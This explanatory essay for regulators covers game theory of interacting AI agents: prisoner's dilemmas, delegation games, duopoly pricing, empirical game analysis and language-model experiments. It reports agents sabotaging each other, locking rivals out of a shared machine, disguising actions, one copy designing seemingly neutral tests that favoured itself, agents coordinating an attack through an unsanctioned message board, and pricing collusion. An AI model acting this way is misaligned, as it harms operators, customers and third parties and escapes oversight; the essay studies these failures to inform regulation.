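# Game theory for regulators of interacting AI agents: what it predicts, what it can change, and where it fails for agents that learn

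## Why well-behaved AI agents can produce bad outcomes together

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what other parties choose. Economists use it to analyse auctions, price competition and bargaining, and competition authorities draw on it when they judge mergers and cartels. It now also matters to regulators of artificial intelligence (AI), because software makes a growing number of such choices. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions on someone's behalf, such as setting a price, placing a bid, booking a table or rewriting code on a shared computer. Its operator is the person or firm that deploys it and whose instructions it follows. When agents of different operators act in the same market or on the same computer system, each operator's result depends on what all of the agents do.

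Safety testing mostly looks at one model at a time. Single-model alignment means making and testing a model so that it does what its developer and operator legitimately want, without regard to which other agents it will meet. For example, in the documents it publishes with new Claude models, Anthropic compares their scores on an automated behavioural audit with those of other models. Claude Opus 5 scored better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of these evaluations, and it cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison. For Mythos 5.1, a newer model, Anthropic reported how readily it ignored explicit constraints, invented inputs or falsely claimed to have finished a task.

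These are sensible things to measure, but they concern one model and its users. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, points out that developers build and test today's systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents in a live setting, argues that existing safety evaluations are often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments.

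Learning widens the gap between how agents behave when tested alone and how they behave together. A learning agent changes its behaviour with experience, whether through training, a learning algorithm, or the history held in its context (the text a language model receives when it chooses). A test before release measures the agent before it has interacted with the others, so it can miss changes that those interactions cause.

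### Two loyal agents and a bad result

A game, in the technical sense, is a description of the players, the actions open to each, what each knows, and what each receives for every combination of actions. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that two firms rent capacity on the same data service and that each firm has an agent fetching the data it needs. An agent cooperates if it sends requests at a moderate rate. It defects if it sends as many as it can, which crowds out the other firm and, if both do it, slows the service for both. The profits, in thousands of dollars a day, might look like this:

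| | Agent B cooperates | Agent B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Agent A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns its operator 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Defecting earns more in both cases, so it also earns more on average when A is unsure what B will do. If B cooperates with probability p, A earns an average of 3p by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) by defecting, which is larger by 1 + p. The same is true for B, so both agents defect and each firm earns 1, when each would have earned 3 if both agents had cooperated.

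Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies where no player gains by changing only its own strategy. (A strategy is a player's plan for choosing, possibly at random.) An agent that switched to cooperation by itself would reduce its operator's profit from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its operator's profit from 3 to 5 by defecting. Game theorists call a game a social dilemma if each player does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

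Neither agent has a fault that a test could find. An auditor who tested agent A alone, against any simulated behaviour of B, would see it always pick the action that serves firm A best. Firm A would have grounds to complain if its agent cooperated, since cooperating leaves the firm worse off by 2 when B cooperates and by 1 when B defects. This result assumes that the firms play once and cannot sign a binding contract. Changing either assumption can change the result without making the agents any more or less loyal.

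### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) builds a general theory around this separation. A delegation game consists of two games with the same set of actions. One has the payoffs that the agents pursue, and the other has the payoffs that their operators (the paper calls them principals) care about. Only the agents act. A control failure occurs when an agent does not act in line with its own operator's preferences. A cooperation failure occurs when the agents do not work well together, which can happen even when each agent does what its operator wants.

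The paper's opening example has two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both choose the motorway and by 2 if both choose the beach road. If a car takes the motorway when its passenger would have preferred the sea view, control has failed. But even if each car's payoffs match its passenger's exactly, the motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does. A car gets 3 instead of 2 by choosing it when the other car does too, and 6 instead of 0 when the other car takes the beach road. Both cars therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, although they would have averaged 4 if they had split up.

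Sourbut and colleagues then break control and cooperation down further, into four measures that run from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its operator's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best available reply to what the others are doing.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
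- Collective capability is how much the agents gain by working together, as a share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best achievable average payoff. The definition leaves open how they do it: by communication, commitments, norms or anything else.

With these in hand, the paper proves a ceiling on what the operators can lose relative to their best achievable average. The ceiling is a sum of terms. One shrinks as individual alignment improves, one shrinks as the agents make fewer individual mistakes, and one depends on collective capability. (A remainder term covers cases in which the agents' payoffs weight the operators differently from the operators' own payoffs.) Now let control be perfect, and let the agents' payoffs simply be the operators' payoffs. Everything drops out except

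(1 − collective capability) × (best average payoff − average payoff at the worst equilibrium).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the best average payoff is 3 and the equilibrium average is 1, so the operators can lose up to 2 each. With collective capability at one half, the maximum loss falls to 1 each. Work on control cannot lower this maximum, because the control terms are already zero.

Better control can even leave the operators worse off. By the paper's definition, an agent that cooperates in the one-shot dilemma has an individual capability of 0, because cooperating is its worst available reply. Yet if two agents both cooperate by mistake, each firm earns 3, compared with 1 if the mistake is corrected in both.

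Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to prove that even when operators have perfect control of their agents, the outcome can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible. For example, each operator's result could be scored from 0 to 100. If both agents cooperate, each operator gets 99, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, its operator gets 100 and the other gets 0. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves each operator 98 points worse off than mutual cooperation would, even though nothing is wrong with either agent.

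Such losses can occur even when interests are not sharply opposed. The paper's second proof uses the traveller's dilemma, in which two travellers claim compensation from an airline for identical lost luggage. In a common version, claims run from 2 to 100 dollars, the airline pays both travellers the lower claim, and it moves 2 dollars from the higher claimant to the lower one. The two payments never differ by more than 4 dollars, so the travellers want nearly the same thing. Yet if both claim 100, either can get 101 by claiming 99 instead. The other then does better with 98, and the undercutting stops only at 2. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the full amount available.

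These existence proofs show that the gap between control and cooperation can be wide, but they don't show how often it is. In the paper's simulations of random games with about ten outcomes each, the operators' payoffs rose with each of the four measures when the other three were held at 0.9, and the alignment measures mattered more than the capability measures. So work on single-model alignment does help on average, at least in small games without any particular structure. But markets and shared resources often have the structure of a social dilemma.

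Sourbut and colleagues found that capability is much harder to estimate from observed play than alignment, which is a practical problem for regulators. If agents always play the same way, an observer can't see what they could have achieved by playing differently. Observing agents only together also shows little about how well each would do alone, and vice versa, so an inspector who wants to measure cooperation has to observe them both alone and together.

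### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Cooperation failures do not all need the same remedy. Hammond and colleagues classify them by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone outside the group wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure among agents that have the same objective. The survey reports an experiment with two language models fine-tuned on different conventions for making way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either convention works when every driver follows it, and both models had the aim of clearing a path. Paired with each other, they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, whereas models without this fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

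The survey defines conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example, because both firms get 1 when they could both get 3. In another of the survey's examples, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for the user, but if many people's assistants do it, nobody can get a table and the restaurants are half empty.

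Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose. The usual example is a market, and the survey cites German petrol stations, whose margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms. Collusion can also occur outside markets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

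A regulator has to know which kind of failure it is dealing with, because a remedy for one can make another worse. If the two firms in the payoff table are sellers and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, the payoffs can stay the same, but customers pay for the 3 that each firm earns. Letting the agents communicate would help the cars on the road but harm these customers. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to diminish as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, since in those cases the agents are succeeding at what they were built to do.

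### Three copies of one model with incompatible tasks

Payoff tables omit much of what language models do when they interfere with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a conflict that researchers staged after seeing something similar in actual use. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model were instructed to convert the same Python server software, each into a different programming language. The copies worked from separate machines on a shared fourth machine, and none had any information about the others at the start. Episodes lasted up to four hours, and the researchers ran 120 for each model.

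Every model in the test soon treated the other copies' changes as deliberate obstruction. The copies grew more aggressive in sabotaging each other's work and protecting their own. Some shut their rivals out of the shared machine, and some disguised what they were doing. How the runs ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one copy locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out.

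More capable models can do damage faster, and they do not always make more truces. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, ranks Sonnet 5 second in truces and concludes that the ability to break out of the fight does not simply rise with a model's intelligence. Models of the Mythos class often locked the other copies out before they resolved anything productively. In some runs of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, a copy won by force and then reversed its victory in favour of a truce.

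In many of the truces, the copies cleaned up the harm they had done, explained the clash of instructions and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a tournament to see which language performed best, and the losers handed the software over. In one case the copy working in Rust, a language known for speed, considered which tests would look neutral to the others while favouring Rust, and it won. The two losing copies dropped the tasks their operators had given them because of a procedure the agents had negotiated among themselves. At most one of the three instructions could have succeeded, so this cooperation was far better than hours of sabotage. But it also reduced the operators' control, since none of them had approved the tournament.

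The experiment shows something slightly different from the prisoner's dilemma. The older models misbehaved by any standard, since few operators would call sabotage faithful service. One could describe their conduct as an ordinary alignment failure that appeared only when they interacted with other agents, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on testing models in isolation. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not emerge by itself from greater intelligence or from "alignment at the individual level".

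There are two reasons to be cautious about the encouraging figure for Mythos 5. First, another LessWrong post, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the question of whether the truces arose spontaneously or whether Anthropic had trained for cooperation. If it had, other developers could presumably do the same, but they might not. Second, copies of one model tend to act alike, which may make it easier for them to recognise each other's situation and settle. An agent from another developer might exploit an offer of a truce.

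### Would agents aligned with everyone solve it?

One could object that the agents in these examples serve too few people. If each agent served everyone its actions affect, or at least obeyed the law, there would be no dilemma, and aligning each model on its own would be enough.

The objection holds in the data-service example. An agent that maximises the two firms' combined profit will cooperate whatever the other agent does, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. When both agents are of this kind, each firm earns 3.

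But firms have to choose to deploy those agents. A firm that deploys one gets 3 if the other firm does the same and 0 if the other firm deploys an agent loyal only to that firm. A firm that deploys a loyal agent gets 5 if the other firm does not and 1 if it does. These are the payoffs of the original dilemma, so each operator has the same reason to choose a loyal agent as the agents had to defect. Operators' interests differ, and an agent that gives them all equal weight is a poor product for the customer who pays for it. A developer that trains its own models to be generous also cannot control how competitors train theirs. Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much where private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently.

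Even a shared goal would not be enough where agents lack information about each other. Suppose the two cars now both maximise their passengers' combined payoff, which is 8 if they split up, 6 if both take the motorway and 0 if both take the beach road. Each car should take the road the other does not, but without communication neither can tell which road that is. If the cars are identical and must follow the same rule, the best they can do is to take the motorway with probability 0.8. They then end up on the same road 68% of the time, and the expected total is 6.4, compared with 6 for selfish cars. The shared goal recovers 0.4 of the 2 missing points, and a simple message between the cars would recover the rest.

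Messages help less when agents have a reason to mislead each other. Suppose a seller would accept anything above 40 for an item and a buyer would pay up to 60. Any price in between benefits both. But the seller's agent doesn't know the buyer's limit, and a higher demand brings more money if the buyer accepts it. If the agent demands 65, the sale fails and the two sides lose the 20 of value they could have shared. Hammond and colleagues stress that such failures come from incentives to keep information private rather than from a lack of ability, so general advances in AI may not remove them. An agent instructed to consider everyone's interests would have to learn those interests from agents that gain by misstating them.

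A stronger version of the objection is that a single agent could act for all the parties at once. Hammond and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. Separate agents would no longer need to cooperate, but the single agent would have to weigh the parties' preferences against each other, and there is no agreed method for doing so. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that preferences should be added up at all. Rival firms would also have to hand their decisions to a common agent, and they may prefer not to.

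Agents that reliably obeyed the law would be a considerable improvement on the saboteurs in Anthropic's experiment, but they could still cause harm. An assistant that books every table in town and cancels most of them may break no law, and neither may an agent that uses a data service as heavily as its contract permits. Hammond and colleagues note that existing legislation may not cover collusion between AI systems either, partly because it is hard to ascribe an intent to collude to a simple pricing program. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models, draws on work by Bisconti and colleagues to make the general point that harmful coordination and correlated failures can arise even when each agent complies with the rules locally. Lawmakers can write rules for each agent's conduct that address such harms, but they have to anticipate how the agents' actions will combine.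 In the payoff table, a penalty of more than 2 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice for each agent, whatever the other did, even if each cared only about its own operator.

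## Equilibrium analysis: predicting where a set of agents will settle

A penalty for defecting changes an outcome only if it is large enough to change what the agents choose, so a regulator has to predict how they will respond. The standard method is equilibrium analysis. The analyst sets out the game's players, actions, information and payoffs, finds the Nash equilibria, and compares them with the best outcome the players could reach together. The analyst then changes a rule, such as a tax or a ban, and solves the game again. The difference between the two solutions is the predicted effect of the rule.

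The reason to predict an equilibrium is that in any other outcome at least one player would gain by switching strategies, and a capable agent or its operator should eventually notice. This argument does not show how the agents would reach an equilibrium, and agents that learn sometimes never do.

### A market with two sellers

Suppose that two firms sell similar products and that each has an agent that sets its price. Each unit costs the seller 1. A seller's sales, Q, depend on both prices:

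Q = 10 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price).

If a seller raises its price by 1, it loses 2 units of sales, and its rival gains 1 of them. The agents set their prices once, at the same time, and both know the formula and the costs. Each tries to maximise its own firm's profit.

If the rival charges r, a seller that charges p earns (p − 1)(10 − 2p + r). A small price rise brings in more on each of the 10 − 2p + r units it still sells. But for each 1 added to the price it loses 2 units, and it was making p − 1 on each of those. The best price is the one at which the two effects balance:

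10 − 2p + r = 2(p − 1), which gives p = 3 + r/4.

Both sellers follow the same formula, so if they charge the same price p at equilibrium, p = 3 + p/4, which gives p = 4. Each firm sells 6 units at a margin of 3 and earns 18. If one of them charged 3 or 5 while the other stayed at 4, it would earn 16. No other pair of prices is an equilibrium, because the two sellers' best-response lines cross only once. Economists compare real prices with the Nash equilibrium price of the market played once, which they call the competitive price.

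Suppose the sellers could agree on a common price. Each would sell 10 − p units and earn (p − 1)(10 − p), which is highest at p = 5.5. Each seller would sell 4.5 units at a margin of 4.5 and earn 20.25. Both prefer this to 18, but a price of 5.5 is not an equilibrium. If one seller charges 5.5, the other does best by charging 4.375, which earns it 22.78 and leaves the first with 15.19.

The sellers therefore face a social dilemma like that of the two firms on the data service, but here a regulator wants the dilemma to persist. When both prices rise from 4 to 5.5, consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 36 to 20.25. Customers lose 15.75, while the two firms together gain 4.5, so the "best joint outcome" depends on whose gains and losses the analyst counts. Any price above 4 is supracompetitive in this market. Sellers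 that meet repeatedly may be able to sustain such a price by threatening to retaliate, a possibility the one-shot game leaves out.

### Changing a rule and solving again

Suppose the regulator makes it easier for customers to switch between the two firms. A firm that raises its price by 1 now loses 3 units of sales instead of 2, and its rival gains 2 of those units instead of 1. When both firms charge the same price p, each still sells 10 − p units, so the size of the market hasn't changed.

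Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the competitive price for any market of this shape. With unit cost c and sales of a − b × (own price) + d × (rival's price), it is

p = (a + bc) / (2b − d).

The original market has a = 10, b = 2, d = 1 and c = 1, so the formula gives 12/3 = 4. With easier switching, b = 3 and d = 2, and the price falls to 13/4 = 3.25. Each firm's profit drops from 18 to 15.19.

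The price that maximises joint profit stays at 5.5, so each firm would gain 5.06 by moving from competition to joint pricing, compared with 2.25 before the rule. But the gain from undercutting a rival that charges 5.5 has also risen, from 2.53 to 6.75. The one-shot game predicts lower prices, but the regulator can't use it to predict which incentive would prevail if the sellers met every day.

The same method works for other rules. A tax of 1 on each unit raises c to 2 and the original competitive price to 4.67, so customers pay two thirds of the tax. A price cap of 5 has no predicted effect on competing sellers, although it would rule out a price of 5.5. A cap of 3.5 binds because a seller whose rival charges 3.5 would like to charge 3.875, so both charge the cap.

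### Filling the payoff table by simulation

Few real settings have a sales formula. When an agent bids in a series of linked auctions or negotiates in free text, for example, nobody can write down its profit as a function of its strategy. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys a method for such cases that researchers have developed since about 2000. The analyst builds a simulator of the setting, picks a manageable set of strategies, and runs them against each other in every combination. The analyst then enters the average results in a payoff table and solves it like any other game.

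Their running example has three bidders and three goods, sold one after another to the highest bidder, who pays the amount bid. Each bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Wellman and colleagues simulated each distinct combination 10,000 times. These are one bidder's average payoffs when its two rivals use the same fraction as each other:

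| Bidder's own fraction | Rivals both bid 0.3 | Rivals both bid 0.5 | Rivals both bid 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| **0.5** | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| **0.7** | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

If all three bidders bid 0.3, each gets 51.5, and a bidder that switched would get 44.2 or 28.9. This is the game's only equilibrium. With five bidders, everyone bidding 0.3 is no longer an equilibrium, because each gets 37.6 but could get 39.2 by switching alone to 0.5.

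The table grows quickly as players and strategies are added. Ten players choosing among ten strategies produce ten billion combinations, or 92,378 if the players are interchangeable. Analysts therefore often simulate only part of the table, or fit a statistical model to fill the gaps. They can also have a computer search for strategies. In policy-space response oracles, the analyst solves a small table and trains a new agent to do as well as possible against the solution. The analyst then adds that agent to the table and repeats the cycle until new agents gain little.

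A regulator can use the same methods to test a rule before adopting it. Wellman and colleagues describe a simulated supply-chain competition in which trading agents were buying far too many supplies. Researchers asked whether higher storage costs would prevent this, and solved a separate game for each of several storage costs. Agents bought less as the cost rose, but they still bought too much at every cost the researchers thought reasonable.

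The method also works with language models. *Game of Phones* (2026) pits models playing phone scammers against models that try to waste the scammers' time. It estimates a payoff table from the simulated calls and uses the equilibrium as a benchmark for how well each side has learned to play.

### Choosing which agent to deploy

Each operator chooses an agent before any agents interact, and the best choice may depend on what the others deploy. One such game was the choice between a loyal agent and one that serves everybody, which recreated the prisoner's dilemma. Madmon and Tennenholtz study these games in general in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treating each available agent as an action and its average result against the other side's agent as the payoff.

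In their example, two firms send agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, costly model or a cheap one. Firm 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the negotiation more efficient and also shifts bargaining power towards firm 2. The payoffs are:

| Firm 1's model | Firm 2's model | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
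| Strong | Cheap | 3.41 | 4.81 | 8.22 |
| Strong | Strong with tool | 2.82 | 4.64 | 7.46 |
| Strong | Cheap with tool | 2.51 | 5.04 | 7.55 |
| Cheap | Strong | 4.84 | 2.24 | 7.08 |
| Cheap | Cheap | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Cheap | Strong with tool | 4.05 | 2.36 | 6.41 |
| Cheap | Cheap with tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |

Whatever the other firm does, firm 1 does best with the cheap model and firm 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each earns 3.90, although both would earn more with strong models and no tool. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model, but firm 1 earns 4.62 and firm 2 earns 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but firm 2 loses 0.05, so it has a reason to oppose the ban.

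Madmon and Tennenholtz also built a table from recorded bargaining between 13 language models, all now several generations old. The unrestricted game had one equilibrium, in which the two sides chose different Claude models. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, raised the predicted total payoff by about 11%. When the outdated version was allowed, there was a further equilibrium in which both sides chose it, and the total payoff was lower than with no restriction. Adding one agent to a regulator's list of permitted agents could therefore make the outcome worse than having no list.

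### Several equilibria

When a game has more than one equilibrium, the theory alone does not predict which one will occur. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two firms choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, firm 1 gets 5 and firm 2 gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each loses 2. Both matching outcomes are equilibria.

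A third equilibrium has each firm choosing its own favourite format with probability 7/12. The firms then fail to match about half the time, and their expected combined payoff is 1.83, compared with 8 in either of the other equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a book on choosing among equilibria in 1988, but game theorists still have no generally accepted rule.

A regulator can look at which format agents already use, because they will probably stay with it. It can also calculate the worst equilibrium and judge whether that would be tolerable. Sourbut and colleagues use this worst case in their ceiling on operators' losses. Or the regulator can give the players a shared signal to coordinate on. Suppose a trusted third party tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both firms. Each then gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other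 follows it. This is a correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player gains by replacing any action it is told to take with another.

### Equilibria that are hard to find

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, if players may randomise. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, showed that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. The reason every problem in this class has a solution can be illustrated with an enormous network of one-way roads, in which each junction has at most one road in and one road out. If a junction has a road out but none in, the route that starts there must end somewhere, but the only known way to find the end may be to drive through an astronomical number of junctions.

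A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would solve every problem in the class quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The first proof covered games with four players. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures by Tim Roughgarden, recounts how Chen and Deng extended it to two players and how the result came to cover close approximations. Fast methods exist for rougher approximations. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites a 2023 algorithm for two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. It finds an outcome in which neither player can gain more than 1/3 by switching strategies.

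The result shows that equilibria can be hard to calculate, but it matters to regulators more as a reason to doubt that agents will reach them. Daskalakis and colleagues ask how long economic agents take to reach an equilibrium, and conclude that in some games it may take prohibitively long. If no computer can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, a market of computers may not find it either. Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that anyone who cites the existence of equilibria in debates about free markets should accept that the difficulty of finding them is also relevant.

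But the theorem concerns the worst case. The proof builds games whose equilibria imitate a computer circuit gate by gate, and few markets look like that. The duopoly above took two lines of algebra. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, solves two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It also finds correlated equilibria, as long as the analyst can list every player's actions. However, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that in polytope games, where each player picks a point from a region bounded by linear constraints, even an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium.

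The difficulty is acute for language models, because a strategy can be any way of turning a conversation into text. One way to reduce it is to restrict the strategies being studied. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) considers language models that run social media accounts, and reduces each one's strategy to weights on the groups of people whose opinions it will reflect. An account gains from appealing to large groups, and loses if it contradicts itself or resembles the other accounts too closely. The platform's ranking rules determine how much each of these counts. This simplification lets Wang and colleagues write the equilibrium as a formula. They find that every model may ignore the same group's opinions at equilibrium, however well each is aligned on its own, and that changing the platform's incentives can prevent this.

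### Payoffs and strategies the regulator does not know

In the duopoly, the regulator knew the sellers' costs. Suppose instead that it believes the unit cost is 1 when it is really 2.5, and it sees both firms charging 5. It would calculate a competitive price of 4 and suspect collusion, even though 5 is the competitive price at the true cost. Firms know their own costs and have an interest in overstating them to an investigator. With AI agents, the regulator may also not know what objective the operator wrote into the instructions.

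Small errors in payoffs can abruptly change the predicted equilibrium. In the auction table, three bidders who all bid 0.5 get 36.8 each, and one that switches to 0.3 gets 36.9. If simulation noise had reversed those two numbers, the table would have had a second equilibrium. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that the equilibrium picked by standard selection methods can change abruptly when payoffs change slightly. The most that a player could gain by switching is much less sensitive to payoff errors. If every payoff in a table is within 0.1 of its true value, that gain is within 0.2 of its true value. A regulator is therefore safer asking how much any player could gain by switching than whether an outcome is exactly an equilibrium.

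Missing strategies are a worse problem, because no amount of extra simulation reveals them. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with strategies 1 to 4 in which the true equilibrium is for both players to choose 4. An analyst who included only the first three would predict that both choose 3 and get 3 each, when either could get 8 by switching to 4. The predictions also don't improve steadily as the analyst adds strategies. A player could gain 3 by leaving the predicted outcome when the table contains only strategy 1, 4 when it contains 1 and 2, and 5 when it contains 1, 2 and 3. The gain drops to zero only when the table is complete. An operator can create a new strategy by editing a prompt, so a regulator's table for language-model agents will rarely be complete for long.

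### How closely language models match the predictions

Measurements from 2026 suggest that equilibrium predicts language models' behavior well in some one-shot games and poorly in others. Pricing is among the games it predicts better. When Keppo and colleagues gave a mid-sized open model the formulas for demand and profit, it came within 5% of both the competitive price and the monopoly price, though they used a different demand formula from the one above.

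Good results in famous games are less informative. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reports that in one-shot, two-action games, models trained to follow instructions are closer to equilibrium than base models, which are trained only to predict text, and suggests that instruction training may reinforce textbook answers. *Equilibrium Residuals* raises a similar doubt about benchmarks built on games like the prisoner's dilemma, whose solutions appear thousands of times in training data.

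Models do badly when the equilibrium requires them to be unpredictable, as an inspector choosing whom to visit must be. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current models on a two-player game in which Row wins more if the players' choices match and Column wins more if they differ. Foster raised Row's prize for matching on one action, Top, from 2 to 8 times a base amount. At equilibrium Row should still choose Top half the time, because Column would exploit the pattern if Row chose it more often. When the prize was highest, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time, much as human subjects had in an earlier experiment. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model calculated the right probabilities but still picked a single action.

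The models couldn't choose at random even when Foster told them the probabilities to use. When asked to choose one option a third of the time, for example, they nearly always chose the likelier one. When they could see their earlier choices, several models chose so that their totals would match the probabilities. One model produced 48 sequences of ten even-odds choices, and each option came up exactly five times in every sequence. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an opponent can still exploit this kind of play from one round to the next, even though it matches the equilibrium frequencies.

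When Foster specified the probabilities, a tool that supplies random numbers cut the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game itself, however, some models often did not use the tool, and an opponent could still earn 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. An agency that uses a language model to schedule inspections should therefore set the probabilities itself and draw the random numbers outside the model.

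Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, report what looks like a much better result. They generated new two-player card games, which the models could not have memorised, and calculated exact equilibria for 27 of them. The five frontier models they tested broke even against an opponent that played the equilibrium, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra made the best available decision against that opponent 99.1% of the time. This is compatible with Foster's findings, because an equilibrium opponent does not exploit predictability. In Foster's game, a Row player that always chose Top would also break even against such an opponent. The strongest models in the card games hardly randomised either, although Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal by exploiting this.

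Models can also do better together than the equilibrium predicts. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had two copies of a model play once without communicating. They told each copy to maximise its own reward and said that its counterpart was the same model. On their scale, 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5 to 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is mutual defection. But several smaller open models scored below −0.5 in games that reward choosing different actions, because both copies tended to make the same choice.

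In a market, this kind of success would hurt customers. If both sellers in the duopoly used copies of one model and knew it, they might price above 4 even in a single meeting, which a regulator relying on the equilibrium would not expect. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents cooperated when their prompts described several rounds of a game in which rival producers choose how much to sell. The agents seemed able to solve the optimisation problem, and their written reasoning centred on fairness.

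## Learning dynamics: when agents that adapt reach an equilibrium and when they do not

An equilibrium is an outcome that no player has a reason to leave, but agents that learn usually don't start at one. Predictions based on equilibrium, such as the formula that Wang and colleagues derived for social media accounts, assume that the agents reach it. Whether they do depends on the game and on how they learn.

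In the two-seller market, very simple adaptation is enough for prices to approach the competitive price of 4. Suppose both sellers start at 5.5 and then, in each period, set the price that would have been best against their rival's last one. Both charge 4.375 in the second period, 4.09 in the third and 4.02 in the fourth. Each step removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 4.

Players using the same rule never settle in matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Row wins 1 if the choices match, Column wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. If both choose heads, Column switches to tails, Row follows, Column switches back to heads, and the cycle repeats. At the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability one half. An inspector and a firm are in this position if the firm is hiding something at one of two sites and the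 inspector must choose which one to visit.

### Multiplicative weights

An agent that replies only to the last round ignores all its earlier experience and is easy to predict. Multiplicative weights is a standard method that avoids both faults. In one common version, the agent does the following:

1. It gives every action a weight of 1.
2. It picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
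3. After the round, it works out what each action would have paid.
4. It multiplies each action's weight by a growth factor raised to the power of that payoff. If the factor is 2, a payoff of 1 doubles the weight and a payoff of 0 leaves it unchanged.
5. It goes back to step 2.

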